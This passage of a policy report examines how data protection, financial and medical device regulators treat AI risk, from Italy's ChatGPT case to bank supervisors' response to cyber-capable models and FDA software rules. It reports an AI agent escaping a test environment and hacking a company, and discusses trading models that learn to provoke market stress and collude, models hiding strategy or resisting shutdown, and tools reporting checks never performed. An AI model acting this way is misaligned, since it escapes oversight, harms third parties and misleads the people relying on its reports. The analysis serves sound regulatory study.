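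The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision, including the fine, on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to a lead authority, which is the authority of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so each authority could act for its own residents. On 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its main European office. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date, but the court held that a pending case must move to a new lead authority if there is one at any time before a final decision.

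The Italian court ruled against the Garante because of where OpenAI had put its office, which has nothing to do with the danger of its product or its handling of data. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Canadian regulators did, and found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The article also reports that other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

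### A false statement becomes inaccurate data

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, though it has no general rule against falsehood. In its announcement of the 2023 order, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the Garante said that ChatGPT's output does not always match the facts, "so that inaccurate personal data are processed".

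Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. That works well for a wrong address in a customer file, but a chatbot composes each answer afresh, so an error may not exist until someone asks the question. The Garante anticipated this and required OpenAI to offer deletion where correction was technically impossible. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and that people could send requests by email or through a form. In its final decision, the Garante treated inaccuracy as a continuing breach and left the matter to the Irish data protection authority.

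OpenAI's best defence is that it trains the model to generate text, not to be a reference work about people. As Chiara explains, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT accepted that purpose but pointed out that users are likely to take the answers as accurate anyway, so the company must explain how unreliable they can be. A warning is of limited use to a person the answer gets wrong, though, and accuracy is the right category for that harm. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children.

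It covers only statements about people. If the same chatbot invents a safe load for a bridge, it has not processed inaccurate personal data, although the error could kill someone. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users that it might produce false information. The possible breach was the missing warning, so it did not matter whether the false information was about a person or a bridge. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the case ended in January with binding commitments from the company. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Act would not itself have obliged DeepSeek to give that warning, so in this case older consumer law covered a risk that the AI Act did not.

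### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the app stores in January 2025. Politicians worried that the Chinese government could read users' conversations, that the chatbot repeated official views on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and that China was catching up in AI. Several governments banned it from official devices. Data protection authorities needed a more specific objection, based on data protection law.

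On 28 January the Garante gave the two companies behind DeepSeek twenty days to explain what data they collected, why, and where they kept it. They replied within two days. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) called the reply entirely unsatisfactory because the companies claimed that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The same day, 30 January, the Garante blocked them from processing Italian users' data. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains the legal grounds for the block. The GDPR applied because Italians could still reach the chatbot through its website. The companies had not appointed a representative in the EU, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and would not explain their legal basis for processing the data. The order was to last until they fixed these problems.

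South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission worked more cooperatively with DeepSeek and got a quicker result. DeepSeek accepted its advice to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025, though existing users could keep using the service. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent or proper notice. The text users typed had gone to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The commission told DeepSeek to delete that text and appoint a local representative. DeepSeek had already stopped the transfers and added a way to opt out of training, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

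Both authorities addressed part of the public's concern, because a foreign state can more easily read conversations that a company stores within that state's reach. Neither case addressed the model itself. DeepSeek had released its parameters for anyone to download, so an Italian firm could still run it on its own computers, with the same political slant and weaknesses, without sending any data outside the firm.

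### Brazil and Meta's training data

Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) intervened in the training of AI models. In June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on public posts and photographs. Many Brazilians objected to a company using years of their family pictures for training. That same month, Human Rights Watch reported finding photographs of Brazilian children in a large dataset, not made by Meta, that was used to train AI image generators.

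On 2 July the ANPD suspended the training, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. It gave four grounds under Brazil's data protection law, which resembles the GDPR. Legitimate interest looked like the wrong legal basis, especially because posts can reveal sensitive matters such as religion or health. Meta had also explained the change poorly, made it hard to object, and taken too little care with children's data. The authority did not have to show that a model had harmed anyone, or even that one existed yet.

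The suspension lasted eight weeks. On 30 August the ANPD let Meta go ahead on condition that it notified users, gave users and non-users a simpler way to object, and left out the accounts of under-18s until the authority had decided the main case. In Europe, Meta paused its training in June 2024 at the Irish authority's request and resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and a better objection form, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. In both places the authorities changed whose data went into the model, but they had no reason to ask what Meta's models would be able to do afterwards.

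### Dubai's rules for autonomous systems

The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial law, added a regulation on autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to its data protection rules in September 2023, rather than only interpreting existing rules. Its data protection commissioner enforces the regulation, known as Regulation 10. The definition covers machine-based systems that process personal data, whether humans or the systems themselves set the purposes.

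Firms that use such a system must clearly tell people that they use it, what it is for, how it uses their data and what limits apply. Its design must follow principles of ethics, fairness, transparency, security and accountability. For high-risk processing, a firm may use the system only for purposes that humans have defined or approved. The firm must also meet the commissioner's audit and certification requirements and appoint an officer to oversee the system, much as companies appoint data protection officers.

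Much of this could appear in a general AI law, and the rule about human-approved purposes comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the GDPR. A privacy regulator with the power to write rules can consider AI risks beyond privacy. But Regulation 10 applies only to systems that process personal data. A firm using an autonomous system to run a chemical plant in the zone would need neither the officer nor the audit if the system processed no personal data.

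### A dangerous model with nobody's data in it

Suppose a company trains a model only on the genomes of viruses and bacteria, and the model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Because none of the training data relates to a person, the company needs no legal basis for using it, and the EDPB's opinion does not cover the model. The company also does not have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires only for risky processing of personal data.

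If the company offers the model online, the authority gains some power, because customers' accounts and questions are personal data. It could check whether the company keeps this data secure and explains how it uses it. For a serious violation, it could halt the processing of customers' data, which would close the service in that country, as happened with ChatGPT in Italy. The company could then fix its privacy notice and reopen with the same model. If the company monitored customers' questions for signs of weapons work, it would have to justify that monitoring as data processing too. The authority would thus have clearer power over the monitoring than over the weapons risk it was meant to reduce. If the company instead published the model for download, there might be no customer data to regulate.

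A defender of these authorities could reply that the example is contrived, because frontier models are trained on web data, which includes a great deal of personal data. An authority can demand a developer's documents, examine its impact assessment and ask whether it has limited misuse. It can ultimately order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. The EDPB also lists malicious use among the threats to people's safety. A developer that wanted to keep its European customers would probably improve its safeguards before going to court over the limits of those powers.

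This reply is somewhat persuasive, since an agency that can order a company to delete its main product is hardly powerless. But the test for legitimate interest concerns the consequences of processing personal data. Deepfakes fit that test because they harm the people whose faces they use. If someone falls ill from an engineered virus, the cause is not that a model learned from their old forum posts. A court might still accept the connection, since the EDPB's wording is broad, but an authority would take a considerable risk by building a case on it.

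The developer could also easily satisfy the authority by removing the personal data, or making the model anonymous, while keeping all the virology. The model would then be just as useful to a terrorist. The threat of enforcement is also weaker than the list of powers suggests. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Even a bold authority would have no duty to look for dangerous biology. If its staff came across some while checking a developer's documents, they could help most by telling an agency with power over the model itself, if such an agency existed and the law let them share the documents.

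## What do financial regulators count as AI risk?

Financial regulators take an interest in an AI system if it might harm a licensed firm, a market or a customer, whether or not it uses personal data. Prudential regulators, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in the United States, try to keep banks and insurers from failing. Central banks usually also protect financial stability, which is the financial system's ability to absorb a shock without cutting off payments or credit. Conduct regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in the United Kingdom, protect customers from unfair treatment and markets from manipulation. An AI system that misjudges the risk of a bank's loans, sets off a market crash or refuses mortgages to one ethnic group therefore causes a harm that some financial regulator already has a duty to prevent.

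Banks relied on computers long before they used language models, so financial regulators already had expectations about software. They expect a bank to check the calculations behind its decisions (model risk management), to keep essential services running or restore them quickly when something breaks (operational resilience), and to take responsibility for work it buys from outside suppliers. Most of what these regulators have written about AI applies one of these expectations.

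### Model risk guidance that leaves out language models

A bank might use a statistical model to decide who gets a loan or to estimate its losses in a recession. Model risk is the danger that such a model is wrong, or that staff use it for a job it doesn't suit. American regulators issued their main guidance on this in 2011, and on 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. Under the new version, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises, a bank should test a model while developing it, then validate it by checking whether the theory behind it is sound and whether its estimates match what later happens. It should also keep monitoring the model, decide who is responsible for it, and validate models it buys as well as those it builds.

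The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". Their definition of a model would have fit them poorly anyway, because it covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. That includes a credit score but not a chatbot's summary of a customer's file, although a mistake in the summary could cost the bank just as much.

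The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The OCC says it will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Both agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Generative AI is still subject to the general risk management and governance expectations for banks, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. An American supervisor could therefore object if a bank's language model closed money-laundering alerts without opening the customers' files. But the supervisor would have to rely on those expectations and on money-laundering law, without guidance on how banks should validate such a model. Validation is the step most likely to catch false entries before they accumulate.

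The agencies' mandate does not seem to explain this omission, since they could have included generative AI under the same powers. They may have had a good reason to wait. A bank can test a credit-scoring model against years of loans, but a language model can answer almost any question and its developer may update it at any time, so the old tests might require a lot of paperwork and find little. The agencies said that they would soon ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. Even if they extend the guidance, a bank will be validating the model for its own purposes and would have no reason to check whether the same model could help someone attack a power station.

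### Trading models that learn to profit from a crisis

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) is much broader. It comes from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, whose job is to protect the financial system as a whole. The committee was concerned that many banks might rely on models with the same flaw and misprice the same risk, much as lenders did before the 2008 crisis. An outage at a widely used AI supplier could stop urgent payments at several firms at once. Criminals could use AI to attack banks more effectively, though banks could also use it to defend themselves.

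In the committee's most unusual scenario, a firm trains a model to make money and lets it trade with little supervision. Prices move sharply when a market is under stress, and a fast trader can profit from that, so the model might learn to make stress more likely. For example, it might detect that a rival fund has to sell its bonds once their price falls to a certain level, and then push the price down to that level. The committee also considered that models might learn to collude, possibly "without the human manager's intention or awareness".

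This is close to what AI researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The trading firm wanted profit but presumably not a crisis. The committee also recognised that such a model might ignore the law on market abuse and that its managers might not understand why it had taken a position. In thinking about bond markets, the central bank had arrived at concerns that are a core part of the wider worry about misaligned AI.

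The committee did not consider other parts of that worry, such as whether a model might hide its strategy from the people checking it or resist being switched off. It said little about what in the training might produce such behaviour, whether a developer could detect it before anyone used the model, or what harm it might do outside the economy. Hospitals and electricity grids are not the committee's concern, though a general-purpose model that had learned to create emergencies and profit from them would be at least as worrying there.

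The omissions may not matter much for trading models. The Bank found that trading firms and hedge funds tend to build their models in-house, so the developer is often a firm that the regulators already supervise. The regulators can ask the firm how it trained the model, investigate it for market manipulation and hold a named senior manager responsible. Few agencies are as well placed to deal with a misaligned system, though the regulators would be less so if the firm rented a general-purpose model from a developer abroad.

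The scenario was also hypothetical. Firms were experimenting with autonomous trading, but the Bank saw no sign that it was widespread, partly because many markets do not produce enough good data to train on. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 55 per cent of financial firms' uses of AI involved some autonomous decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. About half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the figures on autonomy are probably out of date.

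Members of Parliament later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the criticism in April 2026. The Bank said it was running simulations, including tests of herding, in which many traders make the same move at once.

### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said surpassed "all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, and at first gave access only to about 50 large American companies. Banks had good reason to worry, because many run old software, they depend on the same few suppliers, and an attack that stopped payments at several of them could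 damage confidence in the rest.

Bank supervisors reacted within days. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported in mid-April that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, was preparing to ask them how ready they were. Canada's banking regulator issued a bulletin that same month that named Mythos. The regulator tied its advice to three existing guidelines, on technology and cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

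By May, large American banks with early access to Anthropic's Mythos were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, but banks in the euro area could not use it. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, said in an interview that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). The ECB could order a bank to repair its systems, but it could not make Anthropic share the tool that would have shown what needed fixing.

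On 15 May the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA published a joint statement. They judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They said boards should understand the risk and spend accordingly, especially on systems their makers no longer support. Firms should find and fix weaknesses more quickly, automating the work where that made sense. They should also limit who and what can access their systems, keep track of outside software (including open-source code), check their insurance, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

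The three authorities asked nothing of the companies that develop the models. They also didn't claim to be asking anything new of banks, since a footnote describes the statement as a reminder of existing messages. A narrow mandate can't be the whole explanation for leaving out developers. The Bank and the FCA could plausibly say that developers were outside their remit, but the Treasury is a government ministry and can propose legislation. A simpler explanation is that the three were writing to banks about what banks should do.

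The ECB made firmer demands of its banks. In a letter of 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the chair of its supervisory board told each bank's chief executive to submit an action plan by 31 October (Buch, 2026). The plan had to cover faster repairs, better detection of intruders, and checks on suppliers, among other things. The letter went to all 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). To free up staff for the work, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months.

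Buch wrote that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. This is a very direct example of reframing, and it is mostly right from a bank's point of view. A bank needs the same repairs and backups whether a criminal is directing the model or an AI agent has broken in without anyone telling it to, and if those defences hold, the bank doesn't need to understand why an AI agent would do this.

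But the difference between those two attackers matters for preventing the next attack. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited by Wealth Professional. A bank supervisor can treat that as another kind of intrusion to prepare for. An agency responsible for loss-of-control risk would want to know why the agent left the test environment, what it was trying to achieve, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Banking law gives a supervisor no general power to demand those answers from a developer.

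Financial regulators in the European Union can refer to a law that covers AI developers, which the British authorities could not. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) is a statement of 31 July from the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets. It is mostly about how financial firms can prevent, detect and recover from attacks. For developers, it refers to the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones. This division of labour is sensible, provided that the AI Act's enforcers hold developers to those duties.

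### Australia: the danger of losing the model

Australia has two main financial regulators. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies and markets. On 30 April, APRA called for a "step-change" in how firms manage AI risk, and on 8 May, ASIC (2026) asked firms to urgently strengthen their cyber defences.

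In June, Anthropic extended access to its most advanced model to selected organisations outside the United States, including some in Australia. Within days, the American government ordered it to suspend foreign access on national security grounds. In a speech later that month, APRA told Australian firms that frontier AI was a cyber risk and also a "third-party risk, a concentration risk and a sovereign access risk", because a foreign government could suddenly cut a bank off from a model it relied on. Boards should therefore ask who controls their access to a model and what they would do without it.

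APRA said that it did not need to take a view on whether the American order was justified. Someone worried about dangerous AI might have seen the order as a safety measure because it kept a powerful hacking tool in fewer hands, but for a regulator of Australian banks it was a hazard. Neither description is wrong, and which one an agency uses can depend on its mandate. APRA also identified a problem that an agency focused on dangerous capabilities could easily have missed.

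APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published on 27 August, reports the results of nine roundtables that the two regulators held in June and July with more than 380 organisations, including some suppliers to financial firms. It warns of "unintended actions and outcomes from increasingly autonomous agentic systems" as well as faster attacks, so the regulators had noticed that an AI agent might do harm without an attacker. Their expectations were still about resilience. They wanted firms to decide in advance who could shut systems down, to test their backups against faster attacks, and to know which suppliers they could not do without. The report treats AI developers only as suppliers that might fail, alongside cloud and phone companies, and the regulators did not ask developers to do anything to their models.

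On 2 September the FCA published *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review of how British firms were using frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. It reports that firms were finding flaws faster than they could fix them. Models could also combine several minor flaws into a route for a serious attack, so ranking each flaw separately no longer worked well. However, many of the models' findings were technically possible but hard to confirm, and experts had to sort through them. The FCA suggested that firms ask their suppliers how they were preparing, but it introduced no rules and asked nothing of developers.

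### A central banker asks for safer model releases

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, went further in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators and has no legal power over banks or AI developers. The letter is dated 28 August 2026, and the FSB published it shortly before a G20 meeting that began on 31 August.

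Much of the letter is familiar. Bailey called cyberattacks the most immediate concern. He asked financial firms and technology providers to fix weaknesses faster, prepare for attacks on several firms at once, and make sure they could rebuild critical systems from scratch. He also warned that the fixes could cause disruption if firms rushed them out without enough testing.

He then raised a concern that many jurisdictions lack protocols "to manage the development, release, and deployment of advanced frontier AI models", according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. He asked governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority. None of the British, Australian or ECB documents had included this request, which goes well beyond banking because safer releases would also protect hospitals and power stations.

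Bailey still argued as a financial regulator. He presented safe release as a priority for financial stability and economic growth, and did not discuss whether a model might help someone make a weapon. But he addressed the release of models even though his organisation had no power over it, and he directed his advice to ministers whose governments could pass laws. India's telecom regulator had likewise addressed risk outside its powers when it recommended an AI authority for the whole economy.

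The letter does not specify how governments should make releases safer, at least in the passages that the FSB and the press have highlighted, so a developer could hardly comply with it or break it. The FSB (2026) said that it was considering its own next steps "within its mandate and expertise". RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026) describes the sound practices on AI that the FSB had already drafted, but these are for financial institutions that adopt the technology.

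Bailey also warned that optimism about AI could make a future fall in the markets worse. Investors had put a great deal of money into AI companies, often with borrowed funds. A financial regulator would be failing at its job if it ignored this risk, but an AI safety institute would probably not list it among the dangers of AI, because it has nothing to do with how models behave.

### What supervisors know about banks' AI

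In April 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published a survey of 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI vendors and 130 central banks and financial authorities, with respondents from 151 countries. It did the research with the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and other international bodies. *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Global News, 2026) reports that only 24 per cent of the authorities collected data on how the industry was using AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. About two in ten authorities had reached "advanced" adoption of AI themselves, less than half the rate among financial firms.

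The respondents answered between October 2025 and January 2026, before Mythos, and some authorities have surely changed their plans since then. Even so, the figures cast some doubt on the idea that mandates determine what regulators see. A bank supervisor can normally demand information from the banks it supervises, so the law rarely stops it from asking about AI. Staff, money and priorities seem more likely to explain why some don't ask. Some financial authorities already ask for more, and guidance in South Korea and Israel covers the reporting of AI incidents.

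The survey also found that 69 per cent of all respondents relied on OpenAI, rising to 76 per cent among those in the industry. Just over half used Google's models and a little more than a third used Anthropic's. A fault in one company's models could therefore reach a large part of the financial system at the same time. It is unclear from these numbers how many banks would be in trouble if OpenAI's service failed, because "relied on" could mean anything from drafting emails to approving loans.

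Regulators generally hold a financial firm accountable for harm even if the AI came from a supplier. This gives banks a strong reason to choose suppliers carefully. This approach works less well when the supplier runs an autonomous system that the bank can neither inspect nor change, because the bank is answerable for faults that only the developer can find.

### When does a supplier come under supervision?

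The European Union and the United Kingdom have partly dealt with this problem by letting financial regulators oversee some suppliers directly. The EU does this through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the European Supervisory Authorities use these to identify suppliers whose failure would cause wide disruption. After designating a supplier as critical, they can inspect it, demand information and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can ultimately require banks to stop using its services.

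ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first 19 designated suppliers on 18 November 2025. They included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the group as large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and specialised financial technology providers.

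In the United Kingdom, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the regulators' advice. Its first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The EU total was still 19 then, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. So by then, neither regime had designated a company because of the AI models it developed. Google and Microsoft develop such models, but they came under supervision as cloud providers.

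Regulators could next designate a stand-alone AI developer as a critical supplier. The Bank of England suggested in 2025 that some providers of AI models might become critical suppliers as banks used them more, and the survey's figures for OpenAI make that plausible. Supervisors can also learn about AI models from cloud companies, since many banks use the models through them. The European Supervisory Authorities have already asked relevant designated suppliers how they are managing the risks of frontier AI, and plan to include those risks in their 2027 inspections.

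Designation would let a financial regulator oversee a developer, but only for some purposes. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that British oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms. If the Treasury designated OpenAI, the regulators could ask whether its service would survive a cyberattack or a power cut, and how quickly it would warn banks of a problem. They might also look at a model that recorded unfinished checks as finished, since that would weaken the service, but their oversight would hardly extend to a model's advice on growing a pathogen, or to a more advanced model that OpenAI was using only internally. These limits come from the regime's purpose, and a legislature can choose a different purpose, as New York's did when it gave the state's financial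 regulator oversight of frontier AI developers.

### The credit union regulator that cannot examine suppliers

The United States has a smaller and simpler gap. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers. Many credit unions are too small to build their own AI, so they buy it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the NCUA, unlike the other banking regulators, has no authority to examine technology suppliers. In 2015 the GAO had asked Congress to consider granting that authority, but Congress had not done so by February 2025.

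Suppose a company sells the same AI lending tool to a bank and a credit union, and the tool wrongly rejects some applicants. The bank's regulator can examine the company, but the credit union's regulator, the NCUA, can only ask the credit union what it knows about the tool, which may be very little. The NCUA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page points credit unions to other bodies' resources for checking suppliers themselves. Those checks are hardest for the smallest credit unions, which have the least money for experts and the least bargaining power.

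Kyle Hauptman, the NCUA's chairman, has argued that more power over suppliers could reduce the quality and quantity of the services they offer to credit unions. The Credit Union Connection, a trade publication, also opposes the auditor's proposal. Hauptman's concern is reasonable, since a supplier might drop a few small customers rather than submit to another inspection. But the other banking regulators already examine suppliers that serve banks, so a company that sells to both banks and credit unions is already subject to inspection. If those regulators were willing to share their findings, the NCUA could rely on them and would mainly need to examine suppliers that serve only credit unions.

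## What do medical device regulators count as AI risk?

Unlike the NCUA, medical device regulators have a mandate that covers device makers more than the hospitals that use the devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale, and the makers must then report serious harm.

These powers depend on a product's intended use, the purpose for which a company offers it. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but generally not if people just happen to use it that way.

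### The chatbot and the sepsis alarm

The American definition of a device is broad. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the statute, which lists an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" and similar articles intended for use against disease or to affect how the body works. The FDA has long applied this definition to software. Under its regulations, the agency judges a company's intent by outward evidence, such as the product's advertising, its design and how it is sold.

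In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also launched a health section where users could connect their medical records, and said the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Commercial chatbots were still outside the FDA's purview in September, according to MedTech Dive.

One example of a regulated device in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), is a program that searches hospital patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse. Such a program might monitor a few hundred people in a single hospital. Far more people may describe a fever to a chatbot, but the chatbot's maker has not offered it for detecting sepsis.

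The boundary between a general-purpose chatbot and a medical device is not firm. The FDA considers software a device if it is meant to give medical recommendations to patients rather than to professionals. A section of a chatbot that interprets people's laboratory results is harder to describe as general-purpose than an empty text box, and the FDA could use that design as evidence that the company intended to give patients such recommendations. A disclaimer would count in the company's favour but would not settle the question.

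### Software that advises doctors

Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded several kinds of software. The most important exclusion here is for clinical decision support, which helps a health professional decide what to do about a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet to fall outside the definition:

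1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't primarily rely on the software.

A small change to a program can determine whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure can go unregulated, but if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it is a device, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to question the answer. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

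In the guidance it published on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, the FDA relaxed its treatment of software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still considers a single, specific answer to fail the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Such a program can therefore recommend a particular antibiotic to a doctor without FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation.

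The fourth condition is hard for language models to meet. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and with what data. A firm that rents a general-purpose model may not know what data the model was trained on. The model can produce reasons for its advice, but these may not reflect how it reached that advice, so a doctor could review a convincing explanation and still miss an error.

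The invented hospital's discharge letters, which reported drug checks that never happened, would be a difficult case under these rules. The FDA lists both drug-interaction warnings and summaries such as discharge papers among the functions that meet the third condition. Even if an outside firm had sold the tool, the FDA might not have regulated it, provided that doctors could see the basis for each check, but here there were no checks to review.

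### Wellness products and the words on the box

Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA goes further in its wellness guidance, which it revised on the same day in January. It does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or to enforce the device rules, including those on reporting harm, against products that are.

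Whether the wellness policy covers a product depends largely on how the company words its claims. A company can say that its app, which tracks sleep and exercise, may help people live well with anxiety as part of a healthy lifestyle. If it says the same app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer covers the app. The revised guidance also lets some wearables estimate blood pressure or blood glucose for wellness purposes and suggest seeing a professional, as long as they don't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

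The FDA does not consider a product low-risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples include sunlamps, lasers and implants. Bad advice might meet the last criterion, but the examples all involve physical hazards.

The FDA's wellness policy works best when the maker has written everything the product can display. A generative app composes its own answers, and one of them might tell a user to change a medicine. Advice meant to direct someone's treatment is outside the policy, so the app could stop qualifying during a conversation, and the FDA might never find out. Companies have already added generative AI to wellness features. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added it in 2024 to give users personalised recommendations, and said the feature did not need FDA review before release.

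### Approving changes before they happen

A company that changes an authorised device in a way that could affect its safety normally has to make another submission to the FDA. This would be slow for software that its maker expects to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The maker describes each change, specifies the tests and what results count as a pass, and assesses the risks. If a later update follows the plan, the maker can release it without another submission.

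Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and expects hospitals to buy a new brand of scanner. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from that scanner if the new version detects at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a fixed set of test images. The plan could not allow the company to make the software detect lung cancer instead, because the FDA expects changes to stay within the software's intended use.

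The FDA approved the first such plans in 2020, two years before Congress explicitly authorised them (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency had found a way to regulate changing software under a statute written for much more stable products.

These plans are less useful to a company that builds on someone else's model. The maker of the X-ray software decides when to retrain it, but a company that rents a model may learn of an update only when the model's answers change. It can ask the developer to keep an old version available, but the developer probably won't do so forever. In August 2026 the FDA asked for suggestions on how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, including through contracts and technical controls.

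### Testing a model that can answer anything

Evidence for a medical device usually depends on a stable product and a stated use. The X-ray company can collect X-rays from the kind of patients its software is meant for, have radiologists label them, and measure how many collapsed lungs the software finds and how often it raises a false alarm. The result applies to that version of the software and to similar patients.

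A general-purpose model has no comparable set of test cases. People can ask it about any illness in any words, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose testers ask 3,000 health questions and get no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of tests), the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in a thousand. At that rate, 230 million people asking one question each would get 230,000 dangerous answers. This limit holds only if the test questions resemble the ones people ask, and only until the developer updates the model.

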